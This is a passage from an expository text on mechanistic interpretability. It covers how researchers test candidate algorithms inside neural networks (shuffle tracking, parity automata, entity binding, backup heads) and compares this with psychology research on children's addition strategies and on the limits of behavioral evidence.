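Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, applied the test to GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers. They fine-tuned it until it correctly added any three numbers from 1 to 10, then looked in each layer for the separate numbers, the sum of each pair, and the total.

Up to layer 4, the replacements worked for each separate number, so the network had not yet added anything. By layer 11, they worked only for the total. Between those layers, replacing *a* + *b* worked better than replacing *a* + *c* or *b* + *c*. Pîslar and colleagues think this is because GPT-2 can attend to the first number, but not the third, when it processes the second.

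But *a* + *b* fitted only partly in those layers. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether a candidate that passes on, say, 70% of pairs is mostly right or misdescribes a network that does something else. Coincidence would produce a much lower score, so the network probably does use *a* + *b* some of the time. They conclude that at any one layer the network holds different quantities for different inputs. An imperfect search for the right axes could also lower the score.

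The candidate consisting only of the complete total passed perfectly in every layer, including the early ones where the network hadn't added anything yet. Copying enough of the activations from the source copies everything the answer depends on, so the network gives the source's answer. A candidate with no intermediate steps will always pass this test, because it doesn't specify how the network gets the total. An accuracy score is therefore meaningful only relative to how much the candidate specifies.

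### Four ways to track a shuffle

*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* gives the fullest comparison of candidate algorithms inside a network. Li and colleagues predicted what each of four algorithms would look like inside a transformer, then checked which patterns appeared. The task was to follow three or five objects through 100 reorderings and give their order after each one.

Two facts about reorderings make several procedures possible. First, any neighboring steps can be combined before the rest, just as (2 + 3) + (4 + 1) gives the same total as adding from left to right, though the sequence of the steps still matters. Second, the *parity* of the final order, meaning whether it takes an odd or even number of swaps to reach, depends only on how many of the steps were odd.

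- **Sequential.** The network keeps the current order and applies one more step in each layer. A series of 64 steps needs about 64 layers.
- **Parallel.** The network combines all the steps in a fixed number of layers, however long the series is.
- **Associative.** The network combines neighboring steps into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on. It needs 6 layers for 64 steps, because 2⁶ = 64.
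- **Parity-associative.** The network first finds the parity of the order by counting odd steps, which takes a few layers whatever the length. It works out the rest of the information by combining steps in the associative way.

The parallel algorithm works for three objects because each reordering is either a rotation or a flip of a triangle. A flip reverses the direction of the rotations that follow, so each rotation counts as forward or backward depending on how many flips came before it. The final order depends only on the number of flips and the net number of rotations. For five objects, nobody knows a comparable shortcut, and none exists if a standard assumption in complexity theory holds.

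*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) illustrates the associative idea with a simpler task, deciding whether a string has an odd number of 1s. The network does this without keeping a running count. For 10110010, a first layer can find the parity of each pair, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1. The second layer combines these in pairs to give 1, 1, and the third combines those to give 0, so the number of 1s is even.

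### What each algorithm should look like inside

Li and colleagues used a version of the interchange intervention that they call *prefix patching*. They ran the network on a corrupted series, which differed from a clean one only in the first step. At one layer, they restored the activations at the first *t* positions from the clean run and checked how far the network returned to the clean answer. Their score is

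(*D*restored − *D*corrupted) / (*D*clean − *D*corrupted),

where *D* is the log probability of the clean answer minus that of the corrupted answer. If *D* is 8 in the clean run, −8 in the corrupted run and 0 after the restoration, the score is 0.5. A score of 1 means that the clean answer is fully back.

The length of the prefix that must be restored shows how far information about the first step has traveled. Before the first layer, that information is only at the first position, so restoring that position is enough. With each layer, it moves one position further in the sequential algorithm, while the distance doubles in the associative algorithm. Restoring too short a prefix has no effect, because the corrupted information has already moved past it.

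The second set of predictions is about probes. Li and colleagues trained one probe for each layer to read the current order at each position, and another to read its parity. The table shows the probe results expected after layer 4 under each idealized algorithm for a series of 64 steps, assuming that the parallel algorithm has finished by then.

| Algorithm | Positions to restore | Length of series whose final order a probe can read | Length of series whose parity a probe can read |
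|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 5 | Up to 5 steps | Up to 5 steps, or none |
| Parallel | All 64 | All 64 | All 64 |
| Associative | 16 | Up to 16 steps | Up to 16 steps, or none |
| Parity-associative | 16 if the clean and corrupted answers have the same parity, otherwise all 64 | Up to 16 steps | All 64 |

The entries "or none" allow for a network that stores the order in a form from which a linear probe can't read its parity.

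A network that uses the parity-associative algorithm should also make a particular mistake. Suppose the clean and corrupted answers differ in parity, and the researcher restores 20 positions after layer 4. The last position already holds the corrupted parity but has yet to collect the rest of the information, which now comes from the clean run. The network should combine the two and give an order with the wrong parity. As with the sum of 10 in the first example, this answer will often match neither run.

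### Two types of network

The networks fell into two groups, one matching the associative algorithm and the other the parity-associative one. Some networks fell into different groups even though they differed only in the order of their training data. None matched the sequential or parallel algorithm, with either three or five objects. Most of the detailed tests used Pythia-160M, a small language model that Li and colleagues fine-tuned on the task. The sequential algorithm was unlikely for long series because Pythia-160M has 12 layers, and one step per layer would take it only 13 steps into a series of 100.

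Probes and patching always indicated the same type of network. In the parity-associative networks, restoring a prefix of intermediate length produced answers with the wrong parity, as predicted. When the clean and corrupted answers had the same parity, both types showed the doubling pattern. For long series, a probe in the early layers of a parity-associative network gave the correct order a probability of about one third. Three objects have six possible orders, three of each parity, so this is what we would expect if those layers encoded only the parity.

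The parity-associative networks also had attention heads that attended almost exclusively to odd steps. Li and colleagues measured how often a head gave significantly more attention to odd steps than to even ones, across series of different lengths. With three objects, the rate for the top head was 90% in a parity-associative network and 3% in an associative one. In the associative networks, the strongest links between positions formed a tree with wider gaps in later layers, but the tree had extra branches that are unnecessary in the idealized algorithm.

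Even networks of the same type can differ in their intermediate quantities. In the parity-associative networks for three objects, the six orders formed the corners of a triangular prism. One triangular end held the odd orders, the other held the even orders, and each long edge joined an odd order to an even one. The pairing varied between networks. So "the rest of the information" was not the same variable in all of them, and "parity-associative" describes a family of algorithms at this level of detail.

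The types also behave differently on long series, so a researcher could have found some of this without looking inside the networks. Li and colleagues recorded the length at which accuracy fell below 98%. In parity-associative networks, parity stayed accurate for longer series than the full order did. In associative networks, both failed at the same length, which was usually greater than in parity-associative networks. The transformers that Zhang and Li studied lost the full order but kept its parity, as parity-associative networks do.

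### Which type a network becomes

The type is visible early in training. Networks that become parity-associative first learn the parity for all 100 steps, then the full order, while associative networks improve at both together. After 10,000 training steps, the errors distinguished the types clearly enough for Li and colleagues to classify the remaining networks by their answers alone. Their figures for how often each type occurs therefore depend on this method, which they had checked against probes and patching in other networks.

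GPT-2 models split about evenly between the types, with or without pretraining on ordinary text. Pythia models tended to become associative if they were pretrained and parity-associative if they weren't. Model size made little difference.

Li and colleagues could also steer which algorithm a network learned by first training it on another task. Networks that first learned to predict only the parity became parity-associative, including Pythia models that would otherwise have become associative. Untrained networks always became associative if they first learned to predict the next token in artificial documents in which certain reorderings tended to appear together. Documents with random reorderings didn't have this effect. Starting with short series and gradually lengthening them didn't reliably steer the choice either, as two of five networks became associative and three parity-associative.

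These experiments support the interpretation of the two types. If parity-associative networks rely on an early parity calculation, teaching parity first should produce more of them, and it does. A description of the two heat-map patterns alone would give no reason to expect this result.

### Necessary but not sufficient

Li and colleagues caution that their signatures are necessary for each algorithm but not sufficient. A network that lacks an algorithm's signature doesn't use that algorithm in its idealized form, but one that has the signature may use a more complicated procedure that also depends on input features none of the four candidates use.

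For example, suppose a network grouped the steps into blocks of 2, 4, 8 and so on, but kept each block as a plain list and worked out the order only at the end. Information about the first step would travel as it does in the associative algorithm, so prefix patching would give the same result. Replacing a whole block with one from another series would not distinguish the candidates either, because a list of steps produces the same final order as their combined effect. The linear probe is more useful here, because it could read the current order of short series in early layers, which is hard to explain if the network had only stored lists.

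An intervention is not always stronger evidence than a probe. Prefix patching shows that the network uses the information stored at a given location, while a linear probe narrows down how that information could be encoded. The two methods can also fail for different reasons, so agreement between them is more convincing than two results from the same method.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set a stricter standard. They call an explanation behaviorally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also closely match the activations at each layer. Interchange intervention accuracy falls between the two, because it alters intermediate steps but compares only outputs.

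All these methods would be easier to judge on networks whose algorithm is already known. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes one way to make such networks, which is to apply interchange interventions during training and train the network to respond as a chosen algorithm would. Researchers could then check whether probes and patching identify that algorithm, though networks trained to match an algorithm may be easier to interpret than ordinary ones.

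### Reading an automaton from a recurrent network

All these tests start from a list of candidate algorithms, but in some networks researchers can recover the algorithm directly. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (van Rossem and Saxe, 2025) does this for a recurrent network. Such a network reads its input one symbol at a time and keeps a single vector of activations, its hidden state, which it updates using only the previous hidden state and the new symbol.

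The task was streaming parity, in which the network reports, after each symbol in a string of 0s and 1s, whether the number of 1s so far is odd. The simplest procedure is an *automaton* with two states, "even" and "odd", that switches state only when it reads a 1. A network could also memorize the answer to every training string. Both procedures answer correctly on all the training strings, which had at most ten symbols.

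Van Rossem and Saxe recovered the network's automaton as follows.

1. They took the hidden state before any input as the starting state.
2. They fed the network strings and recorded the hidden state after each one as a further state.
3. They drew an arrow from each state to the one that followed when the network read a 0, and another for a 1.
4. They labeled each state with the network's output there.
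5. When two strings led to the same hidden state, they merged them into one state.

The merging is safe because two strings that leave the network in the same hidden state will produce the same outputs for any input that follows. This also removes the usual worry about probes, since all the information the network keeps about earlier input has to pass through the hidden state.

During training, the automaton first grew into a tree with a separate branch for every training string, which amounts to a table of memorized answers. A complete tree for strings of up to ten symbols has 2,047 states. The branches then merged until only a limited number of states remained, with arrows leading back to earlier ones. At that point, errors fell suddenly on strings of every length tested, up to 10,000 symbols.

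Van Rossem and Saxe explain the merging with a mathematical model. If two strings need the same answers whatever follows, moving their hidden states closer together can be the quickest way for training to reduce the error. The model predicts that hidden states merge only if there is enough training data, the starting weights are small enough and the strings are long enough. In the experiment, 103,460 pairs of hidden states merged, and in every pair the two strings needed the same answers whatever followed. Tasks based on randomly generated automata gave similar results.

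The trained network still had many more than two states. A standard method for removing redundant states reduced them to "even" and "odd", but this result is little evidence of the procedure the network used. The smallest automaton for a task depends only on the correct answers, so any network that tracks parity perfectly reduces to the same two states, even one that counts the 1s in a cycle of four. The automaton before this last reduction is better evidence, because its structure can show whether the network used a cycle of two, a cycle of four, or a tree of memorized answers.

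The method doesn't carry over easily to transformers, which can attend to every earlier token and don't store all their information about the sequence in a single vector. Van Rossem and Saxe also trained a one-layer transformer on subtraction modulo a fixed number. They saw a similar pattern of merging in its attention weights but not in its hidden activations.

This difference may affect how well each kind of network generalizes. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, trained both kinds on sums modulo various numbers, including parity. They found that learning from sequences of one length helped recurrent networks at other lengths, while transformers learned nearly separate solutions for each length. When the training data contained only final answers, single-layer recurrent networks learned parity from far fewer examples than six-layer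 transformers.

The associative algorithm suggests one reason. A recurrent network uses the same weights at every step, so training on short strings directly improves its handling of long ones. An associative transformer combines pairs in one layer and blocks of 16 in another, and the layers have different weights, so learning to combine short blocks doesn't automatically teach it to combine long ones.

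### From internals back to behavior

Li and colleagues leave open whether language models use these algorithms when following events in ordinary text. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with descriptions of seven boxes. Each text states what every box contains, describes objects being added, removed or moved, and ends with a question about one box.

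Tang and colleagues trained probes on the activations at the last token before the answer, mainly in CodeLlama-13B, a language model trained on code. Probes for whether an object was in the box in question were right nearly 90% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Probes for the location of any object mentioned in the text were right less than 30% of the time, against about 12% for guessing. The box's earlier contents also did not become readable in earlier layers than its final contents. They conclude that the model collects the relevant pieces of text in parallel once it reaches the question, rather than keeping a running record of all the boxes.

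Linear probes could have missed a record stored in another form. But the contrast with the reordering networks is plausible, because the text names every object that is moved, while a list of reorderings doesn't. Tang and colleagues suggest that these names let a model look up the answer without working through the changes. So a network's procedure for an artificial task may be a poor guide to how language models handle a similar task in ordinary language.

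Tang and colleagues' interventions also led to new behavioral tests. When the text removes an object from a box, the model appears to attach a tag that makes it less likely to name that object, whichever box the question is about. This gives the right answer in simple cases, such as removing a jar from Box 2 and then asking what Box 2 contains. But if another box also contains a jar, the tag should make the model more likely to omit that jar too, whereas a model that updated each box separately would not have this problem. The researchers used the tag to predict several kinds of failure that existing tests had missed, and found them in the models' answers. Canceling the tag inside the model corrected some of the errors.

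## Several strategies in one network

Researchers who compare candidate algorithms usually assume that a person or a network uses only one of them. Siegler tested this assumption in 1987 with children's addition. Since Groen and Parkman's work on response times, most psychologists had accepted that young children add by counting up from the larger number. Siegler also timed children, but he asked them how they had solved each problem as well.

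Averaged over all trials, the times again rose in a straight line with the smaller number. But the children reported using counting on in only 36% of trials (Siegler, 1988, *Transitions in Strategy Choices*). They described five strategies in all, and most used at least three.

The children's times supported their reports. The smaller number explained 86% of the variance in their times when they said they had counted on, but never as much as 40% when they reported another strategy. Such reports can still be wrong. In a later study, some children who had audibly started at the larger number said they had counted from one.

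### An average that fits a strategy nobody used

Suppose a child recalls some sums in 2 seconds. For the rest, she counts out both numbers from one, which takes 2 seconds plus 1 second per count. All the sums in the table come to 10, so the size of the smaller number affects neither strategy's time. It only affects how often she counts. (Siegler's children also counted from one more often on 5 + 5 than on 9 + 1.)

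| Sum | Recall | Counting from one | Share of trials with counting | Average time | Prediction if she counted on from the larger number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 + 1 | 2 s | 12 s | 10% | 3 s | 3 s |
| 8 + 2 | 2 s | 12 s | 20% | 4 s | 4 s |
| 7 + 3 | 2 s | 12 s | 30% | 5 s | 5 s |
| 6 + 4 | 2 s | 12 s | 40% | 6 s | 6 s |
| 5 + 5 | 2 s | 12 s | 50% | 7 s | 7 s |

Her average times are exactly what counting on would produce, though she never counts on. Her individual times would show this, because half of those for 5 + 5 are 2 seconds, half are 12, and none is near the average of 7.

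Averaging over people causes the same problem. Widaman, Geary and colleagues (1985), in *Cognitive Processing Strategies for Complex Addition*, timed 22 students in two sessions a week apart. For single-digit sums, counting fitted the group's average times in both sessions. But it was the best fit for only 13 individual students in the first session and 12 in the second, and 11 students had the same best-fitting strategy both times. Some of these changes may be noise, since the competing formulas all predict longer times for larger numbers.

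The choice of problems can also change the mixture of strategies. Siegler and Eric Jenkins gave young children sums such as 24 + 3, which are tedious to count from one. Within two sessions, counting on from the larger number rose from 15% to 65% of the trials that involved counting, and the children kept using it on ordinary sums. So children may learn a strategy from the problems a psychologist uses to reveal it, which can't happen in a network whose weights are fixed.

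### Four situations that averages confuse

In a network, the counterpart of one strategy among several is a *mechanism*, a part of the computation that can produce or support an answer. Averages can mislead in at least four situations:

- Different networks use different algorithms, like the two types that track reorderings.
- One network switches between mechanisms depending on the input, as a child switches between recall and counting.
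- Several mechanisms contribute to one answer, like the two paths Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for addition.
- A backup mechanism acts only when the main one is missing.

A researcher can tell these apart by disabling two mechanisms, A and B, and measuring the logit margin on individual inputs. Suppose the margin is normally 4.

| Situation | Margin without A | Margin without B | Margin without either |
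|---|---|---|---|
| Different networks, and this one uses A | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Switching | 0 on inputs that use A, 4 on the rest | 4 on inputs that use A, 0 on the rest | 0 |
| Joint contribution | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| A with B as backup | 3.5 | 4 | 0 |

Testing a network on many inputs shows whether it switches between mechanisms, because the important mechanism changes from input to input only if it does. If the network doesn't switch, disabling B shows whether A and B contribute jointly, because the margin falls only if they do. If they don't, disabling A shows whether the network keeps B as a backup or uses only A, because only a backup can preserve the answer.

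Two mechanisms can also be fully redundant, with both active and either one sufficient. Disabling one at a time then changes nothing, so both look useless. For this case, *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends starting instead with a run on a corrupted input and restoring one part at a time from a clean run. Restoring either redundant part brings back the right answer. This fails for two parts that are both needed, because restoring one leaves the other corrupted. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves that corrupting parts finds all the jointly needed ones, restoring parts finds all the redundant ones, and either method finds parts whose effects add up. Most automated searches only corrupt parts, so they can miss redundant ones.

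### Three ways to remember who loves what

A language model that reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" may then have to answer "What does Tim love?" Earlier experiments, mostly with two or three such clauses, suggested that models do this by position. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 clauses and found three mechanisms:

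- **Positional.** The model works out that Tim is in the fourth clause and retrieves the item from the fourth clause.
- **Lexical.** The model looks for the clause that contains "Tim" and retrieves the item there.
- **Reflexive.** The model holds a pointer to "tea" and uses it to find "tea" in the text.

The reflexive mechanism helps the model answer questions such as "Who loves tea?" Attention can't use later words, so when the model processes "Tim" it can't yet attach "tea" to it. When it reaches "tea", it can store a pointer to "Tim" on that word. When "tea" appears again in the question, the model retrieves the pointer and uses it to find "Tim".

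All three mechanisms give the right answer on ordinary text, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues used interchange interventions to tell them apart. The base input was the text above with the question about Tim, and the source input was "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea" with a question about Ann. They copied the last token's residual stream from the source run into the base run at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer.

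| Mechanism | What the copied activations specify | Answer from the base text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second clause | jam |
| Lexical | "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | pie |
| None of these (no effect) | Nothing | tea |

An answer of "pie" could also mean that the researchers had copied the finished answer. To check, they used a source whose answer, "cod", didn't appear in the base text. If the activations already held the answer, copying them at the same layer should have made the model answer "cod", but it didn't. Copying them one layer later did, so the model was able to give an answer that was missing from the base text.

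The mixture depended on where the answer was in the list. In the first and last clauses, the positional mechanism almost completely determined the answer. In the middle of a 20-clause list, it accounted for only about 20% of answers in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Many other answers came from clauses near the one the positional mechanism pointed to, as if the model represented the position only roughly. The other two mechanisms mattered more in the middle, with the reflexive one dominating when the answer came first in its clause and the lexical one when it came last. The pattern was similar in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. A researcher who tested only short lists would have found a single mechanism.

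The lexical and reflexive mechanisms also get their information in different ways. Gur-Arieh and colleagues stopped the key word in the question from attending to its earlier appearance in the list. When the answer came first in its clause, accuracy fell to 6%, because the model could no longer collect the pointer. When they blocked the key word's attention to every listed item in every layer, in a case that relied on the lexical mechanism, accuracy was still 90%, because that mechanism needs only the word itself, which is already in the question.

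### How well the mixture fits

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the mechanisms into one formula. If the copied activations point to clause *P* by position, clause *L* by the lexical mechanism and clause *R* by the reflexive one, the score of the item in clause *i* is

*w*_pos × *N*(*i*; *P*, σ²) + *w*_lex × [*i* = *L*] + *w*_ref × [*i* = *R*].

*N* is a bell curve centered on *P*, and each bracket is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The width σ depends on *P*, and *w*_lex and *w*_ref depend on the clauses they apply to. The researchers fitted these quantities to Gemma 2 2B's probabilities, then scored the predictions against held-out data, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

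| Version of the formula | Match |
|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 |
| All three, but with an exact position instead of a bell curve | 0.85 |
| No positional mechanism | 0.67 |
| Equal probability for every clause | 0.50 |
| Exact position only | 0.44 |

The formula based on exact position did worse than spreading the probability evenly, because it put all of it on one clause and was often slightly off.

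The 0.95 is strong evidence that all three mechanisms affect the model's answers, but weaker evidence that they combine within a single answer. For each combination of *P*, *L* and *R*, the researchers averaged the probabilities from 150 runs before fitting the formula. If half the runs gave "jam" a probability of 100% and half gave "ale" 100%, the average would be the same as if every run had split its probability evenly between the two words. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also found that the reflexive mechanism suppressed the lexical one when they pointed to nearby clauses, which suggests they interact within a run. The probabilities from single runs would test this more directly.

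The mixture of mechanisms also differs between networks. *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) applied the same test to 22 models and counted how often each mechanism's answer ranked first. In Qwen2.5 72B, the positional mechanism's answer ranked first in 65% of the cases that one of the three mechanisms explained, compared with 22% in the smallest Gemma 4 model. The models fell into two groups by how they encode word order. Those that use rotary encoding, the standard method, the same way in every layer relied more on position than those that vary or omit it in some layers.

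These models also differed in training data and size, so Enouen and Galhotra examined three small models that differed only in design. Removing the encoding from the layers that can see the whole text cut the ratio of positional to other answers from 0.30 to 0.14. Restricting some layers to nearby text while keeping the encoding in every layer did not lower the ratio.

The change in mixture came with a change in which tasks the models did well. When they had to return every value stored under one key, they scored 81% without the encoding in those layers and 35% with it. When they had to choose one of four similar keys, each sharing two of its four words with the others, they scored 57% without the encoding and 85% with it. This fits a shift toward retrieval by content, which finds relevant items easily but confuses similar ones.

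These experiments used lists in which each item had one place in one clause. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) notes that it is still unknown whether the same mechanisms handle text where each person has several relations spread over several sentences.

### When memorizing replaces generalizing

A mixture can also change during training. In the urn task described earlier, a weighted average of a memorizing and a generalizing predictor matched the transformers' outputs. Wurgaft and colleagues explain the weights as a trade-off between accuracy on the training tasks and simplicity. In slightly simplified notation, the log odds in favor of memorizing are

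γ*N*^(1 − α) Δ*L* − Δ*C*.

Here *N* is the number of training steps, and Δ*L* is how much lower the memorizing predictor's average loss is on the training tasks. Δ*C* is the penalty for that predictor's greater complexity, since it has to store every urn. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated complexity by compressing each predictor's code and data. They fitted only three constants to the transformers' outputs: α, γ and one that sets the size of the complexity penalty.

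Early in training, *N* is small and the penalty favors the generalizing predictor. As *N* grows, the memorizing predictor's lower loss counts for more and eventually outweighs the penalty. The two predictors are equally weighted when *N* = (Δ*C*/(γΔ*L*))^(1/(1 − α)). If α were 0.5, doubling the penalty would make the generalizing phase last four times as long. More urns increase the penalty, so the switch to memorizing happens later. If there are so many urns that both predictors do almost equally well, the switch may never happen. Wider networks seem to have a lower penalty and memorize sooner.

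The account also worked for linear regression and for a classification task. In regression, it explained an average of 97% of the variance in the transformers' predictions. But this fit does not show that the network contains two mechanisms. In the earlier example, one predictor gives a red ball a probability of 68% and the other gives 60%. A network that gives 64% might calculate both and average them, or it might make a single calculation from an intermediate assumption.

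*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* shows from internal evidence that networks use two different mechanisms on a similar task, in which each sequence comes from one of *K* random processes. In the generalizing networks, attention finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages what came next. In the memorizing networks, attention averages information about neighboring pairs into a vector that identifies the process, which a later layer uses to produce the stored probabilities. Copying this vector from one sequence to another made the network predict as if the second sequence came from the first one's process.

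Near a threshold of about 94 processes, some of 64 networks soon developed the generalizing circuit and others never did, although they differed only in their random seed. Averaging over all 64 would suggest that they had a half-formed circuit, but hardly any did.

The researchers explain the split as a race between circuits. Whichever circuit predicts better early on gets more influence over the output, and training then improves it more than the other. The threshold roughly doubled when they slowed the learning of the generalizing circuit, and rose tenfold when they supplied the identity of the process, which makes memorizing easier. Slowing one circuit doesn't change the final loss or complexity of either solution, so a trade-off between those two quantities alone would not predict the shift. However, the fitted constants in Wurgaft and colleagues' formula depend on how the network learns,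 so the formula might still account for it.

### Forcing one strategy at a time

When people choose their own strategies, it is hard to tell how good each one is. Suppose a child takes these times:

| Problem | Recall | Counting |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 s | 3 s |
| Hard | 5 s | 4 s |

The time recorded for a strategy depends on both its speed and the difficulty of the problems it was used on. A child who always picks the faster strategy recalls the answers to easy sums and solves the hard ones by counting. A psychologist would record 1 second for recall and 4 seconds for counting, and might conclude that recall is four times as fast. If the child used each strategy on equal numbers of easy and hard sums, recall would average 3 seconds and counting 3.5.

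Siegler and Patrick Lemaire introduced the *choice/no-choice method* in 1997 to avoid this bias, according to *Strengths and Weaknesses of the Choice/No-Choice Method in Research on Strategy Use*. In the choice condition, people solve each problem however they like. In each no-choice condition, they have to use a different assigned strategy on every problem. The no-choice conditions show how fast and accurate each strategy is on the same problems, and comparing these results with the free choices shows whether people pick the strategy that suits the problem. The method only works if people follow the instruction, and someone told to count may still recall the answer first.

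Researchers can disable one mechanism in a network to test how the others perform without it. Disabling the positional mechanism, for example, would let them measure how well the lexical and reflexive mechanisms perform on every clause, including those where they normally contribute little. But the remaining parts of the network learned to work alongside the disabled mechanism and may compensate for its loss, so their performance without it may not reflect what they do in the intact network.

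### When the rest of the network compensates

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers disabled one attention layer in a language model, another layer made up for part of the loss, and it gave this problem its name. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measure a well-studied case in GPT-2 small, where three attention heads help produce "Mary" after "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The correct name normally leads the other by 2.57 logits, and disabling all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28 because eight backup heads largely make up for them. Disabling the main and backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

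Disabling a perfectly dormant backup in the intact network has no effect, so this test can't distinguish the backup from an irrelevant part. Gong and colleagues measured each head's effect twice, with the three main heads present and with them disabled, and ranked the heads by how much their effect grew. This ranking placed a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best ranking from the intact network. Disabling other sets of three heads that did similar damage did not reveal the backups, so the result depends on which heads are missing, not just on how much damage is done.

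Compensation is rarely this neat. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, disabled single heads in several models on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct logit and disabling it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up 0.3. Many late heads showed such repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token for the same head and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect. Perhaps 30% of the repair came from normalization, which rescales the residual stream, rather than from a backup mechanism. Disabling a head often shrinks the residual stream, and normalization then enlarges what remains.

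Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that backups in general do not switch on. In their account, some parts of the intact network constantly push against the main mechanism, and disabling it releases them. They tested this by weakening the main signal gradually. On their scale, the dose λ is 1 when the signal is normal, 0 when it is neutral and −1 when it is reversed. The contribution of another part should then follow a straight line,

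*E*(λ) = *own* + γλ,

with a negative γ for a part that acts as a counterweight. If *own* is 1 and γ is −1, the part contributes nothing at full signal, 0.5 at half signal and 1 when the signal is neutral. In the intact network it looks exactly like a dormant backup. A real switch would stay at 0 until the signal fell below some level, so a half dose can separate the two when simple removal can't.

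Ahmad and colleagues applied the test to true-or-false judgments in four language models. Of 81 parts that the main signal could reach, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at half doses fairly well, though other smooth curves might also fit. In GPT-2's name task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. If this is right, those heads belong with the mechanisms that contribute jointly to every answer, not to a separate backup strategy, though at full signal their contributions can cancel out or even count against the answer.

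The same work is a reason for caution about any experiment that disables a mechanism. Researchers commonly set its activations to zero, to their average, or to values from another input. These methods disrupt the mechanism by different amounts, which can also vary from one input to the next. Two researchers who disable the same mechanism may therefore measure different amounts of compensation. Researchers can limit compensation by holding later parts of the network at their normal activations while disabling the mechanism. When Gong and colleagues did this with the heads they had identified, the margin for "Mary" fell sharply.

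## What the evidence cannot settle

Researchers using these methods compare a short list of candidate algorithms. Skeptics object that this can never show which algorithm a system uses, because an algorithm missing from the list might have produced the same evidence. Psychologists debated this objection about behavioral evidence, and skeptics now raise it about evidence from inside neural networks.

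### Equal behavior

The argument about behavior has two premises:

1. A system's answers establish at most its function.
2. Many different algorithms compute any given function.

It follows that answers alone can't identify the algorithm.

The mathematician Edward Moore made the argument exact in 1956, in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*. Moore's machines have a finite number of internal states and move between them as they receive symbols. An experimenter can choose the inputs and read the outputs, but can't open the machine. Some machines with different internal states always give the same outputs. For example, a machine that reports whether it has seen an odd number of 1s could switch between two states or go around a cycle of four. Other machines give different outputs only after the experiment ends. A machine that has tracked parity correctly for 10,000 symbols might still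 have a counter that makes it reverse its answers from then on.

Moore also showed that if two machines have at most *n* states each and can ever give different outputs, some sequence of at most 2*n* − 1 symbols reveals the difference. An experimenter who knew that the machine had only ten states could rule out the 10,000-symbol counter, which needs thousands.

The psychologist John Anderson extended the argument beyond answers in his 1978 paper *Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*. Psychologists disagreed about whether people store mental images as something like pictures or as lists of statements. Anderson argued that behavior could not settle this, because a change in the process can offset a change in the representation. Suppose one theory applies an operation *T* to its representations, and *f* translates each of them into a representation in the rival theory. The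 rival can then use the operation *f T f*⁻¹, which translates back, applies *T* and translates the result forward.

For example, someone adding by counting on might store each number *n* as 2ⁿ and double it instead of adding 1. For 7 + 5, they start from 2⁷ = 128 and double it five times to get 4,096, which is 2¹² and stands for 12. The answers and the number of steps match those of ordinary counting on. If a doubling takes as long as a count, the response times match too, much as Townsend's parallel searches can match the times of serial ones.

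The two procedures would still need different amounts of memory, since 1,000 takes 10 binary digits and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ takes 1,001. The procedures would also fail differently. If the last binary digit of a stored number sometimes turned into 0, ordinary counting on could confuse 11 with 10, but the doubling procedure would be unaffected because 2¹¹ already ends in 0. A defender of the doubling theory could assume a different kind of memory failure, but would then need independent evidence for it, as Pylyshyn demanded. Anderson accepted that physiological evidence might decide between theories that predict the same behavior.

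Resource limits are especially useful for ruling out algorithms in networks, because researchers know a network's exact size. A table with the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers would have about 10²⁰ entries, far more than a network with a few billion weights could store. A 12-layer network can't take 100 steps in sequence in a single pass, and this limit was evidence against the sequential algorithm for tracking reorderings.

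So the argument shows that a set of answers can't prove one algorithm out of all possible ones, but it leaves room for the claim that a child's response times fit counting on better than recall. Psychologists usually have only a few plausible candidates, and many kinds of evidence can distinguish between them. But the right algorithm may not be on the list. When Moshagen and Hilbig simulated people who followed an unlisted rule, the method assigned most of them to a listed one.

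### Many explanations of one small network

Researchers can look inside a network to distinguish algorithms that behave alike, but they still need a standard for deciding whether an explanation is correct. For example, they might require an explanation to predict the results of interchange interventions. If several incompatible explanations meet the standard perfectly, researchers can't use it to choose between them.

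*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) looks for such cases in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Its main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Two algorithms for XOR are "*a* or *b*, but not both" and "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*".

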